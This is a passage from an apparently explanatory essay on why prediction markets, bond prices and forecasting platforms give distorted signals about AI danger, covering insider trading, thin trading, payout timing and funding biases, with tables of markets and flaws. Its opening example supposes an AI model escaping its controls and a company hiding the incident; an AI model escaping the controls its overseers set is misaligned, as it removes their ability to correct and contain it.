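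Inside knowledge can make a price misleading about danger. For example, traders might bet on whether an AI company will report, before the end of the year, that a model escaped its controls. An employee who knows about an escape that the company plans to keep quiet has reason to buy No. The price of a Yes contract falls, which is accurate because there will be no report, but an outsider reads it as good news about safety. If the employee has a say in what the company publishes, she can also help bring about the outcome she bet on. BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (2026) mentions a congressman under investigation for betting on his own appearances.

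Insiders also drive other traders away. A dealer might offer to buy and sell contracts on an event with a 50% chance, when one customer in ten knows the outcome. The dealer loses to that customer every time. To break even, she must charge 55 cents for a Yes contract and pay only 45 cents for one. The other nine customers, who are only guessing, face a 10-cent difference between the buying and selling prices, and many will not trade.

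The exchanges discourage insider trading in different ways. Kalshi noticed "near-perfect" success in the MrBeast editor's trades, identified him itself and announced the case. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket does not ask its customers to identify themselves, but it records every trade on a public ledger. A blockchain engineer spotted the Google employee's account because it had won 22 of 23 bets, and the FBI traced its owner through his cryptocurrency payments.

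These methods work best against people who win repeatedly. An AI company employee who makes one large bet on one launch leaves no record of repeated wins. By June 2026, the exchanges were racing to curb the practice, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

Prosecutors have only recently begun to pursue trading on company secrets. The Google case was the first over confidential commercial information, according to National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs*, and it concerns a man living in Switzerland who traded on an exchange outside the United States. Employers are also adding rules. OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and Apple restricted its employees' trading in November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). If such rules work, prices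 on AI launches will become more independent of the laboratories but less accurate.

### Where the trading goes

Prediction markets now handle billions of dollars a month, but sport accounts for most of the volume on Kalshi and more than a third on Polymarket. Much of the rest is about politics, companies and celebrities.

| Market | Money traded or staked |
|---|---|
| When Anthropic will sell shares to the public | $6 million |
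| Whether Iran's supreme leader will lose power within weeks | $6 million |
| Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading | About $3 million |
| How often Elon Musk will post in one week | $686,000 |
| Whether OpenAI will announce AGI in 2025 | $358,000 |
| What AI researchers will tell a survey about extinction | About 3,300 units of play money |

The two Anthropic figures date from 28 October 2026 and appear in CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. The contracts on the share sale drew tens of millions of dollars in total. The AGI contract drew about half as much money as the contract on one week of Musk's posts.

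Astral Codex Ten lists big questions that the exchanges mostly don't cover, including whether AI will turn out to be misaligned and whether today's methods will lead to AGI. Some take too long to settle, and others are conditional or hard to judge. American regulators also dislike contracts they consider insensitive, such as bets on wars, and would probably object to one on mass deaths from AI.

Traders have little reason to research a contract with low trading volume. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster sells for 10 cents, and an analyst discovers that the true chance is 5%. If she can buy only $1,000 of No at 90 cents before the price moves, her expected profit is $56. That would barely pay for an afternoon's work, and she may have to wait years for it. On a contract with $6 million of trading, the same discovery could be worth thousands of dollars.

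Prediction markets on AI danger have fewer insiders than those on launch dates and share sales, but they also have far fewer traders, so a few enthusiasts may determine the price. Government bond markets involve enormous sums, but their traders give little attention to AI.

### Which way each flaw pushes

The flaws vary with the market and the event, so they do not cancel out neatly. For a disaster with survivors, a prediction market's flaws mostly raise the price. If enough people trade the contract and the price is still well below a researcher's estimate, that is fairly good evidence that well-informed traders disagree with the researcher. For extinction, traders could not collect a payoff, which pushes the price towards zero whatever they believe, so the same gap would be almost no evidence of disagreement.

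| Flaw | Where it applies | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can collect after extinction | Prediction markets, bonds | Reassurance |
| Waiting for a payout makes it unprofitable to bet against unlikely events | Prediction markets | Alarm |
| Owners of AI shares buy protection against bad news | Prediction markets | Alarm |
| Investors buy bonds for safety or to cover pensions | Bonds | Reassurance |
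| Governments and data-centre builders borrow heavily | Bonds | Alarm |
| Investors who grew rich on AI shares have more influence | Prediction markets, bonds | Faster AI progress, with no clear lean on danger |
| Someone moves the price on purpose | Thinly traded contracts | Either, but alarm is cheaper |
| Employees trade on company secrets | Contracts on AI companies | Either, and reassurance if the company hides an incident |
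| Traders and forecasters rely on laboratories and funded researchers | All three | The same as the researchers' own bias |
| Philanthropies worried about AI pay for the platform | Metaculus, Manifold, Forecasting Research Institute | Probably alarm, though the institute's low estimates show little sign of it |
| Contests with few questions reward forecasts of 0% | Forecasting platforms | Reassurance |
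| Few people trade | Contracts on AI danger | Either, depending on who turns up |
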